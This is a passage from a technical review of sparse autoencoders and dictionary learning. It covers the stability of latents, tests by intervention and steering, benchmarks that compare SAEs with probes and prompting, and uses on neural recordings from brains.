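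Other latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. A small dictionary might have separate atoms for "blue" and "square", while a large one has an atom for "blue square", which needs only one active coefficient instead of two. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the atoms of another SAE, using 2,304 new atoms to reconstruct 49,152 existing ones. The atom for Albert Einstein became a combination of atoms for science, famous people, Germany and a few other things. Given descriptions of the new atoms that made up a latent, a language model picked that latent out of five 73% of the time. The new atoms also resembled those of a 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

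Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic. But the decompositions explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, so a large part of a typical atom was not a combination of the others. Even a perfect decomposition would not settle whether the latents are atomic. A network might use "Einstein" as a single variable whose direction overlaps with "scientist" because the two have similar effects on the next word. The results show that neither size gives a complete list of the network's units, so researchers who find a stable dictionary at one size should check which of its atoms also appear at other sizes.

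### What one can claim

A few repeated fits can show that a dictionary is unstable, but they are weak evidence that a particular atom is stable. An atom that reappears in all of three other fits could still have a true reappearance rate as low as 37%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is at least 95%, the atom would have to reappear in all of 59 other fits. When running that many fits is impractical, statistics from a single fit may help. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), six such statistics together ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

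If an atom keeps reappearing when the fit is repeated, a practitioner can claim that this data set and fitting method reliably produce it. The claim is stronger if the atom also appears with different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and types of SAE, because an atom that is an accident of one setting is less likely to appear under others. If its latent is active on the same inputs each time, researchers can reuse its label and activity in later work. An atom that passes all of these tests may still not be a true feature, since an absorbing latent could pass them too.

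If repeated fits recover the same subspace but not the same atoms within it, the claim should be about the subspace. One can plot the activity within the subspace, or change that activity and observe the effect, but a label for one of its atoms describes only one way of dividing it. The subspaces from different fits also have to overlap clearly more than random subspaces with the same number of dimensions do.

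If neither reappears when the fit is repeated, the dictionary is only one fit's description of the recordings. It may still be useful, since a latent that detects fraud on new data is a working detector even if no other SAE contains it. But such a dictionary is not a reliable basis for counting a network's features, or for concluding from a missing latent that the network doesn't represent something. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting SAE latents as one valid approximate decomposition. That wording suits most current SAEs, including those with many stable atoms.

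## Showing that a network uses what was recovered

A dictionary can reconstruct a network's activity well and reappear in every fit without containing any variable the network uses in its computation. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights show that some of the structure in the recordings comes from the input text alone.

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the statistics of the recordings, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. For example, activity might split neatly into one part for color and another for shape, while every later layer responds only to particular combinations, such as red circles. A reader objected in the LessWrong comments that this doesn't prove the approach is doomed, and the person who replied agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive.

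The reconstruction loss weights features by their size, regardless of whether the network uses them. Suppose feature A has strength 3 on 10% of inputs and no effect on later layers, while feature B has strength 1 on a different 10% and determines the output. Leaving out A adds 0.9 to the average squared error, and leaving out B adds only 0.1. An SAE that can represent only one of them will learn A every time we train it.

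### The training text changes the dictionary

The text an SAE is trained on also affects which features get an atom. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tested this on a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using the "refusal direction", which earlier work had linked to whether chat models refuse harmful requests. SAEs trained on the model's activity for web text couldn't reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable atoms, and their most relevant latent changed the model's behavior less effectively than the direction itself. SAEs trained on chat data did better on both tests.

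The network was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the text. A missing latent may therefore mean only that the feature was rare in the SAE's training data. Even a latent that exists may not transfer to new text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that they performed inconsistently outside the original domain.

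### Putting the reconstruction back

Interventions can show whether later layers respond to what the dictionary contains. The simplest is to replace the activity at one layer with its reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and measure how much worse the network's predictions get.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced GPT-2 small's activations at layer 6 with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction of them. On their test text, this raised the model's loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token) by 0.145, from 3.139 to 3.284, and its perplexity from about 23 to about 27.

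Researchers often convert this to a percentage called loss recovered:

(loss with activity removed − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activity removed − original loss).

If removing the activity altogether raised the loss to 10, for example, the SAE would recover (10 − 3.284)/(10 − 3.139), or 98%. If removal raised the loss only to 4, the same SAE would recover 83%. A high percentage may therefore mean only that removing the activity does enormous damage, so it should be reported with the increase in loss that the SAE causes.

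A small increase in loss shows that the reconstruction keeps most of what later layers need on typical text. This tests the dictionary as a whole and doesn't show whether the individual atoms are the right ones. For example, a dictionary with one atom per neuron recovers 100% of the loss because it reconstructs the activity perfectly. An average over tokens can also hide a complete failure on rare inputs.

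### Removing an atom

To test one atom, researchers change its coefficient and leave everything else alone. They first compute the SAE's reconstruction error, then edit the code, decode it, and add the error back. The edited activity is

y + (new coefficient − old coefficient) · dⱼ,

so the edit only moves the activity along the atom dⱼ. Setting the new coefficient to zero removes the atom.

If the output changes, the activity along dⱼ mattered on those inputs. But the network may be using a different direction that overlaps with dⱼ, as with the three atoms earlier. A useful test is to remove equal amounts along other directions and compare the effects, although a wrong atom that overlaps strongly with the right one could still pass.

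A lack of effect is ambiguous too, because another atom can make up for the one removed. Suppose a later unit responds whenever a₁ + a₂ is greater than 1, and both coefficients are 2. Removing either atom leaves a sum of 2, so the unit still responds and neither atom seems to matter when tested alone. Removing both turns the unit off. Absorption makes this more likely in practice because it spreads a feature over many latents.

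Attempts to use removal for practical purposes have had mixed results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which removing latents worked better than the baselines at preventing a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). In another, holding latents related to bioweapons at fixed values was less effective than simpler methods at removing knowledge of bioweapons.

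### Adding an atom

Researchers can also raise a latent's coefficient to steer the model, for example to make it talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Success shows that the latent's direction is enough to produce the behavior, but not that the model normally produces it this way, especially when the coefficient is far higher than any that occurs on real text.

The inputs that activate a latent are also a poor guide to the effect of adding it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored the two separately. For each latent, they found the 20 tokens its atom would promote most if fed directly into the model's output layer. The latent's input score is the share of its strongest activations that fall on those tokens. For the output score, they amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the model then was to produce one of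 the 20 tokens.

One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Strong steering with this latent made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair, and strong steering produced "hair hair hair". Few latents scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones.

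Failed steering is therefore weak evidence against a latent. The "primary" latent may correctly represent what the model has just read, and the repeated "school" suggests that later layers respond to it.

Other work tries to predict which atoms will steer well. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the crowding of an atom's neighborhood partly predicts how much steering the atom needs. On Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted whether an atom would respond at all, but not the order among those that did. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the atoms most strongly associated with a behavior is not the best way to produce it.

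Copying a coefficient from one input to another can still mislead, though it seems safer because the value comes from real text. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) warn of an illusion that affects this kind of test. For example, let the activity be (x, z), where x is 1 or −1 depending on the input. Later layers use only z, which is always 0 on real inputs.

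The atom (0.71, 0.71) has a coefficient of 0.71 for the activity (1, 0) and −0.71 for (−1, 0). Replacing the first coefficient with the second changes the activity from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The later layers now read −1, so the output changes just as it would if the atom carried the variable x. But z never varies on real inputs, so the network wasn't using this route before the intervention. Checking whether each part of the atom both varies with the input and affects the output would reveal the problem.

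### Tracing effects between layers

With a dictionary at each of two layers, researchers can test which latents in the first affect which latents in the second. The direct method is to remove an atom at the first layer, run the network up to the second, and compare the codes there with those from an unmodified run. Doing this for every pair is slow, so researchers often use a linear estimate, multiplying the first latent's coefficient by the second latent's sensitivity to that coefficient.

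The estimate can be far off. Suppose a ReLU latent outputs max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1.5), and a₁ and a₂ are both 1, so the output is 0.5. The estimated effect of each input is 1, but removing either one lowers the output by only 0.5, to 0. If the latent is off, the estimate is zero for every input, even one that would turn the latent on if it increased slightly.

A traced pathway can also pass through activity that the dictionary leaves out. Braun and colleagues cite work by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024), who found that a significant share of some effects went through the reconstruction error rather than the latents. A diagram that shows only latents would miss this share. Incomplete tracing can still be useful. Marks and colleagues used it to find and remove latents that biased a classifier.

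A transcoder makes tracing easier by using a sparse code from one layer to predict the output of a later one. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to study how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Latents for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latent in the model itself, the line ended with a different rhyme. This check was important because a transcoder replaces part of the original computation and might reach the same output in a different way.

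### Training on the output instead of the activity

The tests so far come after the fit. Braun and colleagues built one of them into the training. Their end-to-end SAE doesn't try to reconstruct the activity at its own layer. Its output goes through the rest of the frozen network, and the loss is

KL(new predictions, original predictions) + λ‖a‖₁.

KL divergence measures how much the two sets of next-token probabilities differ. In the earlier example, training with this loss would keep feature B and drop A.

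However, an SAE trained this way could get the right output by a route the network doesn't normally use, so a second version also penalizes the squared difference between the new and original activity at every later layer.

Braun and colleagues trained all three types of SAE on GPT-2 small, each with 46,080 atoms, and compared SAEs of each type that had similar effects on the loss.

| SAE at layer 6 | Active latents | Atoms in use | Increase in loss |
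|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents for a similar result, so it probably uses many of them to represent structure that matters little to the output. Giving it a larger dictionary or more training data didn't noticeably help. The atoms in the end-to-end SAEs were less similar to their nearest neighbors, which suggests less feature splitting. The end-to-end SAEs scored at least as well on automatic interpretability, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

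The purely end-to-end SAE had much larger errors at later layers, and its atoms differed considerably between random seeds. Different sets of atoms can therefore produce nearly the same predictions, so matching the output doesn't identify the network's variables. The version also trained to match later layers reproduced their activity about as accurately as the ordinary SAE did, and its atoms were similar across seeds. Some resembled the ordinary SAE's atoms, while others were very different.

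This version seems the better choice for finding features that matter to the network. But because it is trained to preserve the output, its success at doing so is no longer independent evidence that the network uses those features. Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability should aim to explain more of the network's performance anyway. That justifies the objective, but testing what each atom does would still require removing or adding atoms individually. The main results also come from two small models, and matching later layers may bring back some features that have no effect on the output.

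### Probing in difficult conditions

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with linear probes. They collected 113 data sets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared probes that used Gemma-2-9B's activity directly with probes that used only the 16 or 128 SAE latents that differed most between the two classes.

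With plenty of clean data, ordinary probes have little need for help. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to be more useful in four harder situations, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to learn something irrelevant:

- **Scarce data:** as few as 2 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** as few as 5% of examples in one class.
- **Label noise:** up to half the labels flipped.
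- **Covariate shift:** test texts that differ from the training texts, for example in another language.

Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test result will find some improvement by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might, and checked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the test score. For label noise and covariate shift, where validation data would be misleading, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

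SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of the four situations. With plenty of data, a practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes sometimes won on individual data sets, but not consistently enough to raise the average. Under covariate shift, they often did worse than logistic regression. The researchers repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

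This is strong evidence against using these SAEs as general-purpose detectors, but weaker evidence about whether the model uses the atoms, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness on such tasks, and leaves open the possibility that future SAEs will do better.

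### Steering on AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in a model and steering the model toward them. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models and tested how well each method could make the model's answers include the concept. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the score 0, while ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

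The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would get 0.5.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
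| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen using labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Using labeled examples instead of automatic labels to choose the latent made detection much better, which means many of the automatic labels were poor, but it didn't improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered even worse than the SAE. Detection and steering therefore measure different things, which fits Arad and colleagues' distinction between input and output.

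Arad and colleagues then used their output score to select latents for AxBench. Selection raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, close to LoRA's 0.602, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. But Wu and colleagues had reported only 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs at these layers. At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over Wu and colleagues' result was therefore present without selection, and must come from other differences in how the two groups steered or scored. Selection also drops the concepts whose latents have low output scores, so a fair comparison would test LoRA and prompting on the same reduced list.

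Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead relabeled latents using Stack Exchange post tags such as "baseball". They kept the best 50 matches and chose a steering strength for each latent. On several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but stayed below prompting. Steering worked almost as well when they left out the output score and chose latents only by how well they matched a tag. This is better evidence than AxBench's that an accurate label can predict what a latent does.

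However, Jørgensen and Hansen looked for concepts that the SAE represents well, whereas AxBench specified its concepts in advance. Their LoRA score also comes from AxBench's concepts, not their own. They suggest that choosing the strength for each latent improved on AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it for each concept too. Both sets of results show that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE is a good way to steer towards any chosen concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

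### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried its Gemma Scope SAEs on a safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) describe probes trained to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. To make the task hard, they added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a harmful text contains. The final test used data sets and jailbreaks that the probes hadn't seen in training.

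Linear probes on the full activity were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and worked on similar new examples, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of its latents. This probe also did worse on the new jailbreaks, so the SAE was probably discarding relevant information, and choosing better latents wouldn't fully solve the problem.

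They suggest that the model may represent harmful intent as a single concept that the SAE failed to learn, or that it may have no such concept, in which case the probe combines many other concepts and the SAE is working as intended. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but the probe is the better detector either way.

This, together with the results on probing, steering and removing knowledge, led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority and to speculate that the field had overinvested in it. They still kept SAEs as one tool among others, particularly for investigating unexplained behavior, and welcomed work on specific flaws such as absorption.

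### Discovering what one didn't know to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that the negative results all concern known concepts. To train a probe for harmful intent, one must already have thought of that concept. An SAE can list candidate concepts when nobody knows which one matters.

Peng and colleagues point to studies that used SAEs to find which properties of news headlines predict how many readers click on them, and which properties of speeches in the US Congress predict the speaker's party. The latents in these studies included one for headlines about protest and one for speeches that criticize Congress for doing nothing. Peng and colleagues also cite work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who didn't specify in advance what the model would represent before writing a rhyme.

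Peng and colleagues explain the failures in probing by noting that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activity. This is a good explanation when training data are plentiful, but it doesn't explain why SAEs failed to help when data were scarce and discarding irrelevant information could have been an advantage.

Their distinction does fit some of Google DeepMind's experience. While preparing the data on harmful requests, the team used SAEs to discover that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned this difference instead of harmful intent. The team removed it before comparing the two methods, so the linear probes had already benefited from the SAEs.

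But SAEs should also be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs could reveal false correlations and poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues accept that they could plausibly have found the formatting problem without SAEs, given more time. SAEs are therefore promising for discovery, but more comparisons are needed in which another method gets the same time and data to produce its own list.

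What researchers need to show about a latent depends on what they use it to claim. If a latent leads them to suspect that headlines about protest get more clicks, they can test this on new headlines, whether or not the language model uses the latent. But the claim that a model plans its rhymes or has a hidden objective is about the model's computation. Finding a latent is only a starting point for such a claim, and the evidence has to come from interventions like the one on "rabbit".

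## Applying the method to recordings from brains

Researchers can record every unit in a layer of a language model, collect billions of activity vectors, and change one coefficient while holding the rest fixed. They can't do any of this with a brain. The equation y = Da + noise stays the same, but each limitation makes one of the conditions for recovering the dictionary and the codes harder to meet.

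Electrodes and microscopes record only some of the neurons, so each atom in the model keeps only its entries for those neurons. Two atoms that differ only in the missing entries become identical, and an atom with no recorded entries disappears. Suppose a region has 100,000 neurons and we record 1,000 of them at random. A feature carried by 5 neurons has a 95% chance of leaving no trace in the recording, compared with less than 1% for a feature spread over 500 neurons.

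The measurements are also noisy. A neuron that fires at 10 spikes per second produces about one spike in 100 milliseconds, and if the spikes occur at random, that count typically varies by about one. Averaging 25 repetitions of the same stimulus reduces the variation to about 0.2, but halving that takes 100 repetitions. Averaging also hides changes between repetitions, such as shifts in the animal's attention. Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee for noisy data applies only below a certain noise level, so above that level a fit may fail even if the true codes are sparse.

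Animals get tired, so experiments are short, which limits both the number and the variety of recordings. A dozen versions of a task may not include the different combinations of features that the uniqueness theorems require.

Interventions in a brain are much coarser than in an artificial network. Current from an electrode typically activates many neurons at once, which in the model means adding an unknown mixture of atoms. Stimulation can therefore show that a region affects behavior, but it can't test a single atom, so evidence that a brain uses a recovered variable is mostly indirect.

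### Recovering codes from compressed images

One of these problems, the missing neurons, may be less serious than it looks. Hillar and Sommer discuss experiments in which researchers compressed 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images into 128 numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of all 256 pixels. They then fitted a sparse dictionary to the compressed patches without using the originals.

The atoms looked like random noise, with none of the striped Gabor patterns that Olshausen and Field's method finds in ordinary patches. But the codes were right, because when the researchers correlated each coefficient with the pixels of the original patches, they recovered the Gabor functions.

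If D is the dictionary for the full patches and Φ is the table of random weights, a patch x = Da becomes

y = Φx = (ΦD)a.

Fitting the compressed patches gives the atoms of ΦD, which look like noise because they are scrambled Gabor functions. But the code a is the same as before. If ΦD and the recordings meet the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem, any exact sparse fit recovers this code, apart from the order and scale of its entries.

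Suppose a system has three neurons, each feature activates one of them, and our equipment records only two numbers, y₁ = x₁ + 0.8x₃ and y₂ = x₂ + 0.6x₃. The compressed atoms are then the familiar (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). When the third neuron alone is active with strength 2, we record (1.6, 1.2), and the only 1-sparse code for this is (0, 0, 2). Two measurements therefore determine the activity of all three neurons if only one feature is active at a time.

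The last step correlates the codes with the original patches. For each atom, it multiplies every patch by the atom's coefficient for that patch and averages the results. If the coefficients have mean zero and are uncorrelated with one another, the contributions of the other atoms cancel and the average is proportional to the original atom. If the coefficients are correlated, the average is a mixture of atoms, and regressing the patches on the codes is safer.

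The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this experiment, because patches of natural images fit the model only approximately. The result also means that a strange-looking dictionary may still be correct. Hillar and Sommer conclude that visible structure in the atoms should not be the only criterion of success.

### What this promises for partial recordings

If recorded neurons behave like random mixtures of features, the number we need to record depends mainly on how many features are active at once and very little on the size of the brain region. With 20 features active at a time, the earlier condition for random dictionaries requires only about 37% more neurons for 100,000 features than for 10,000.

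However, a recording includes only some of the neurons, while every random sum in the image experiment included every pixel and so couldn't miss any part of a patch. If only a few neurons carry a feature and none of them are recorded, that feature is lost. The argument also assumes that the recording is a fixed linear function of the codes. Firing rates can't fall below zero, so the function may not be linear, and electrodes can shift in the tissue, which changes the mixture during a session.

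Even when the method works, it recovers the codes but not the atoms' entries for unrecorded neurons. In the image experiment, the researchers still had the original patches. A neuroscientist doesn't have the rest of the brain's activity, but can correlate the codes with the images the animal saw to find what each atom responds to.

The theory also suggests a test, which is to split the recorded neurons at random into two groups and fit a dictionary to each. The atoms can't be compared directly because the two groups share no neurons, but the codes should agree after reordering and rescaling. If they disagree, there may be too few neurons, too much noise or no sparse structure to find. Agreement would show that the structure doesn't depend on which neurons the electrodes reached, though the structure could still come from the stimuli.

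Hillar and Sommer describe a case in which the recording electrodes mixed the signals. In the rat hippocampus, individual neurons are active at particular places in the animal's environment, but neighboring neurons prefer unrelated places. Each electrode's local field potential combines signals from many cells, and researchers had regarded these potentials as largely uninformative about the rat's position. Fitting a sparse dictionary to recordings from many electrodes yielded components that were each active in one place. Together they covered the whole environment and indicated the rat's exact position. This is good evidence that the components are meaningful, because researchers know the rat's position and can compare it with the components' activity.

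### A proposal about communication between brain regions

Brain regions may also have to read a sparse code through too few channels. Hillar and Sommer point out that usually only a small fraction of the neurons in one region send fibers to another. They discuss a proposal in which the first region's activity is a long sparse vector, the fibers transmit a compressed linear version of it, and the receiving region learns a sparse dictionary for the signals it receives. If the receiving region reconstructs enough of these signals, it must have recovered the original sparse code.

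In earlier theories of efficient coding, a brain region had to reconstruct the sensory input. Under this proposal, it only has to reconstruct the signals it receives, so it can learn from locally available information. No one needs to specify what each fiber means, and the receiving neurons can represent the features in any order.

The theorem shows that such a scheme could work if transmission is linear and the first region's activity is sparse. It doesn't show that learning at synapses would find the right dictionary, or that any two regions communicate this way. The half-split test could provide some evidence, because if the proposal is right, the projecting neurons alone should be enough to recover the codes of the region they come from.

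### Sparse factors in motor cortex

Large recordings now make it possible to look for sparse structure in brain activity. For the preprint *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) recorded from the motor cortex of two macaques as they played a game. Each monkey pushed on a fixed handle to control the height of a Pac-Man icon and tried to follow a moving path of dots. One monkey learned 12 patterns of force and the other 11, including slow ramps, constant forces and waves of up to 3 cycles per second.

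Although the task involves force in only one direction, it took more than 75 principal components to account for 90% of the variance in the activity of 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other. Four components were enough for 134 motor units, whose activity mirrors that of the spinal neurons that drive the muscles.

The researchers then applied sparse component analysis, which approximates the activity with a small number of factors and favors factors that are inactive most of the time. It captured 94% as much variance as principal component analysis did.

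| | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,257 | 864 |
| Force patterns | 12 | 11 |
| Factors found | about 26 | about 24 |
| Factors active per pattern (average) | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Patterns in which a factor was active (average) | 3.0 | 4.9 |

The factors fell into rough groups. One group was active when force rose slowly, and another when it fell slowly. During a slow wave, the first group was active and then the second, and each was also active during the matching ramp. This reuse matters because, with only a dozen patterns, a factor that appeared in just one of them might only summarize that pattern.

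Amematsro and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that the method can't invent sparse factors because doing so would increase the reconstruction error. Rotating the factors within the space they span leaves the error unchanged, so the method can choose the sparsest rotation. Their better evidence is that the factors for the motor units were not sparse, even with a stronger preference for sparsity. But the motor units' activity has only about four dimensions, which leaves far fewer rotations to choose from. A stricter control would use artificial activity with as many dimensions as the cortical data but no sparse structure.

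Another analysis, which did not use sparsity, supports the same conclusion. It measured how much groups of force patterns shared the same dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.85 for the motor units but only 0.41 and 0.51 for the two monkeys' cortical neurons. Slow waves and slow ramps scored 0.81 in both monkeys, while fast waves and slow ramps scored 0.36 and 0.44. The cortex therefore seems to use different directions for different parts of the task, whether or not the 26 factors are exactly the right ones.

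The researchers consider about 100 neurons too few for such an analysis. Without noise, 26 neurons would be enough for 26 linearly independent atoms, so noise is probably why more are needed. Each factor accounted for 1.1 to 6.3% of the captured variance. A small factor can still matter, as in the earlier example of a weak feature that determined a network's output. In the first monkey, a single direction predicted force almost perfectly (R² = 0.99) but accounted for at most 13% of the variance.

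The study did not include an equivalent of removing a latent from a language model. The researchers "silenced" the factors for slowly rising force in their own decoder, not in the monkey's brain. Predictions of that force got worse, which shows that the factors contain information about force, but not that the spinal cord uses them as separate variables.

### Finding cells and patterns of spikes

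Non-negative matrix factorization, which Jonas and Kording applied to the microprocessor, is a related method that is useful at an earlier stage, for finding the neurons themselves. In calcium imaging, a microscope films brain tissue in which active neurons glow more brightly. Neighboring cells overlap in the image, so one pixel may contain light from several. The factorization can rebuild each frame as a background plus a sum of cell shapes (the atoms), each multiplied by its current brightness (the code).

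Suppose two cells have the shapes (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1) across three pixels. If their brightness values are 2 and 3, the camera records (2, 2.5, 3). The middle pixel receives light from both cells, but each outer pixel receives light from a different cell alone, so the outer pixels determine both brightness values.

The assumptions are unusually realistic here because light adds, brightness and shapes can't be negative, and each cell occupies a small area. A person can also easily check whether an atom has the size and outline of a cell and whether a cell is visible at that place in the film. But a correct shape doesn't guarantee a correct brightness, which may still include some light from a neighboring cell. This application shows that a factorization can recover real physical components, but those components are neurons, and finding the features they represent requires a second fit.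 Mistakes in the first fit carry over to the second. For example, two cells merged into one will look like a single neuron that responds to two unrelated things.

Researchers can also use dictionary learning to look for patterns in spike timing. In *Sparse coding and dictionary learning for spike trains to find spatio-temporal patterns*, Tezuka (2015) divided recordings from several neurons into short time bins and used the firing rates in these bins as the activity vector. An atom can then represent a sequence, such as one neuron firing shortly before another. A sparse code suits this problem because several patterns may overlap in the recording.

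Bin size affects what the method can find. If three neurons fire 10 milliseconds apart, bins of 50 milliseconds may hide their order, while very short bins can turn the same sequence into different vectors when its timing varies slightly. Tezuka tried several sizes and reported "possible candidates" for patterns in biological data, but gave no numbers in the one-page abstract. Shifting each neuron's spikes in time by a different amount would be a good control. This preserves each neuron's activity but destroys the coordination between neurons, so real patterns should disappear from the dictionary.

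### A sparse autoencoder inside a neural decoder

Another way to combine the two fields is to train an artificial network on brain recordings and then fit an SAE to the network's activity. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) did this with POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium imaging from the visual cortex of 256 mice to predict what a mouse is seeing and doing from the activity of its neurons. They fitted a TopK SAE with 192 latents to 64-dimensional activity near the transformer's output.

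The best SAE kept 20 latents active and explained 88.5% of the variance. On trials with moving stripes, the original transformer identified the direction about 45% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 40% when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activity. The typical SAE latent was active for 40% of the combinations of direction and flicker speed, compared with 90% for the transformer's own units.

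The earlier measure, k log(m/k) ÷ n, is about 0.71 here, so by that measure recovery is harder than for the Gemma SAE but easier than for the artificial data with 3,200 features. A weakness of the selectivity measure is that Freeman and colleagues matched latents with the stimuli the transformer predicted rather than the ones the mice saw. They used only trials on which the transformer's prediction was confident, but its predictions were wrong more than half the time overall.

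Interventions are easy because POYO+ is an artificial network. Removing latents associated with stripes at 0 degrees mainly harmed its recognition of those stripes. The researchers also found latents related to two types of inhibitory neuron, SST and VIP, which POYO+ had not been trained to distinguish. Removing the SST latents reduced a classifier's accuracy for SST cells from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not affect its accuracy for VIP cells. The drop is less surprising than the lack of effect on VIP, because the researchers had chosen these latents for their association with SST.

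These latents describe how the transformer decodes brain activity. The mouse's brain may organize the same information differently, and training the transformer to report direction encourages it to develop units for direction. The two cell types are more interesting because that training doesn't directly explain them, but they show only that the recordings contain the difference. A latent could still suggest an experiment. If it responds to an unexpected combination of stimuli, researchers can check the original recordings for responses to that combination.

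### Clusters as an alternative

Sparse dictionaries also need to outperform simpler methods. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared an SAE with k-means, which sorts activity vectors into groups and uses the average of each group as a direction. They scored each direction with an automatic measure of visual similarity between the five images that activated it most. In early layers of an image network, this measure matched human judgments moderately well.

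On an early layer of another image network, k-means directions averaged a score of −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE (the units are arbitrary, and higher is better). Both scored higher than single neurons. The SAE was an early type with an L1 penalty, so later types might do better.

K-means can be seen as a dictionary that allows only one active atom per recording. It can't represent a red circle as "red" plus "circle", so it would need a separate group for red circles. The score favors such specific directions because the five images closest to the center of a tight group are likely to look alike. A method can therefore score best in this comparison without finding the variables that combine to produce the activity.

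Klindt and colleagues also applied k-means, but not the SAE, to three sets of brain recordings. Two came from the visual cortex of monkeys, one with 449 recording sites and the other with 159 neurons. The third was brain scans of eight people, each of whom had seen at least 9,000 images. The groups that k-means found were more interpretable than single neurons or single points in the scans. They also carried over better between people and between sessions.

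The researchers suggest that the brain may use superposition. Their results fit this idea, but they also fit simpler explanations. A direction that pools many neurons averages out some of their noise, which could make its top images and its behavior across sessions more consistent. Neurons can also mix features without superposition, as explained earlier. The gap between groups and single neurons even appeared in untrained image networks.

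### Is activity in the cortex sparse?

So far we have assumed that brain activity has sparse codes to find. The best-known reason to expect them is the hypothesis that the visual cortex codes images sparsely, which researchers have tested by measuring how sparse the neurons' activity is. A common measure for N firing rates is

(1 − (average rate)² / average squared rate) / (1 − 1/N).

The sparseness measure is 1 for firing rates of (8, 0, 0, 0), 0.36 for (4, 2, 1, 1) and 0 for (2, 2, 2, 2). It is called population sparseness when the rates are those of different neurons at one moment, and lifetime sparseness when they are one neuron's responses to different stimuli.

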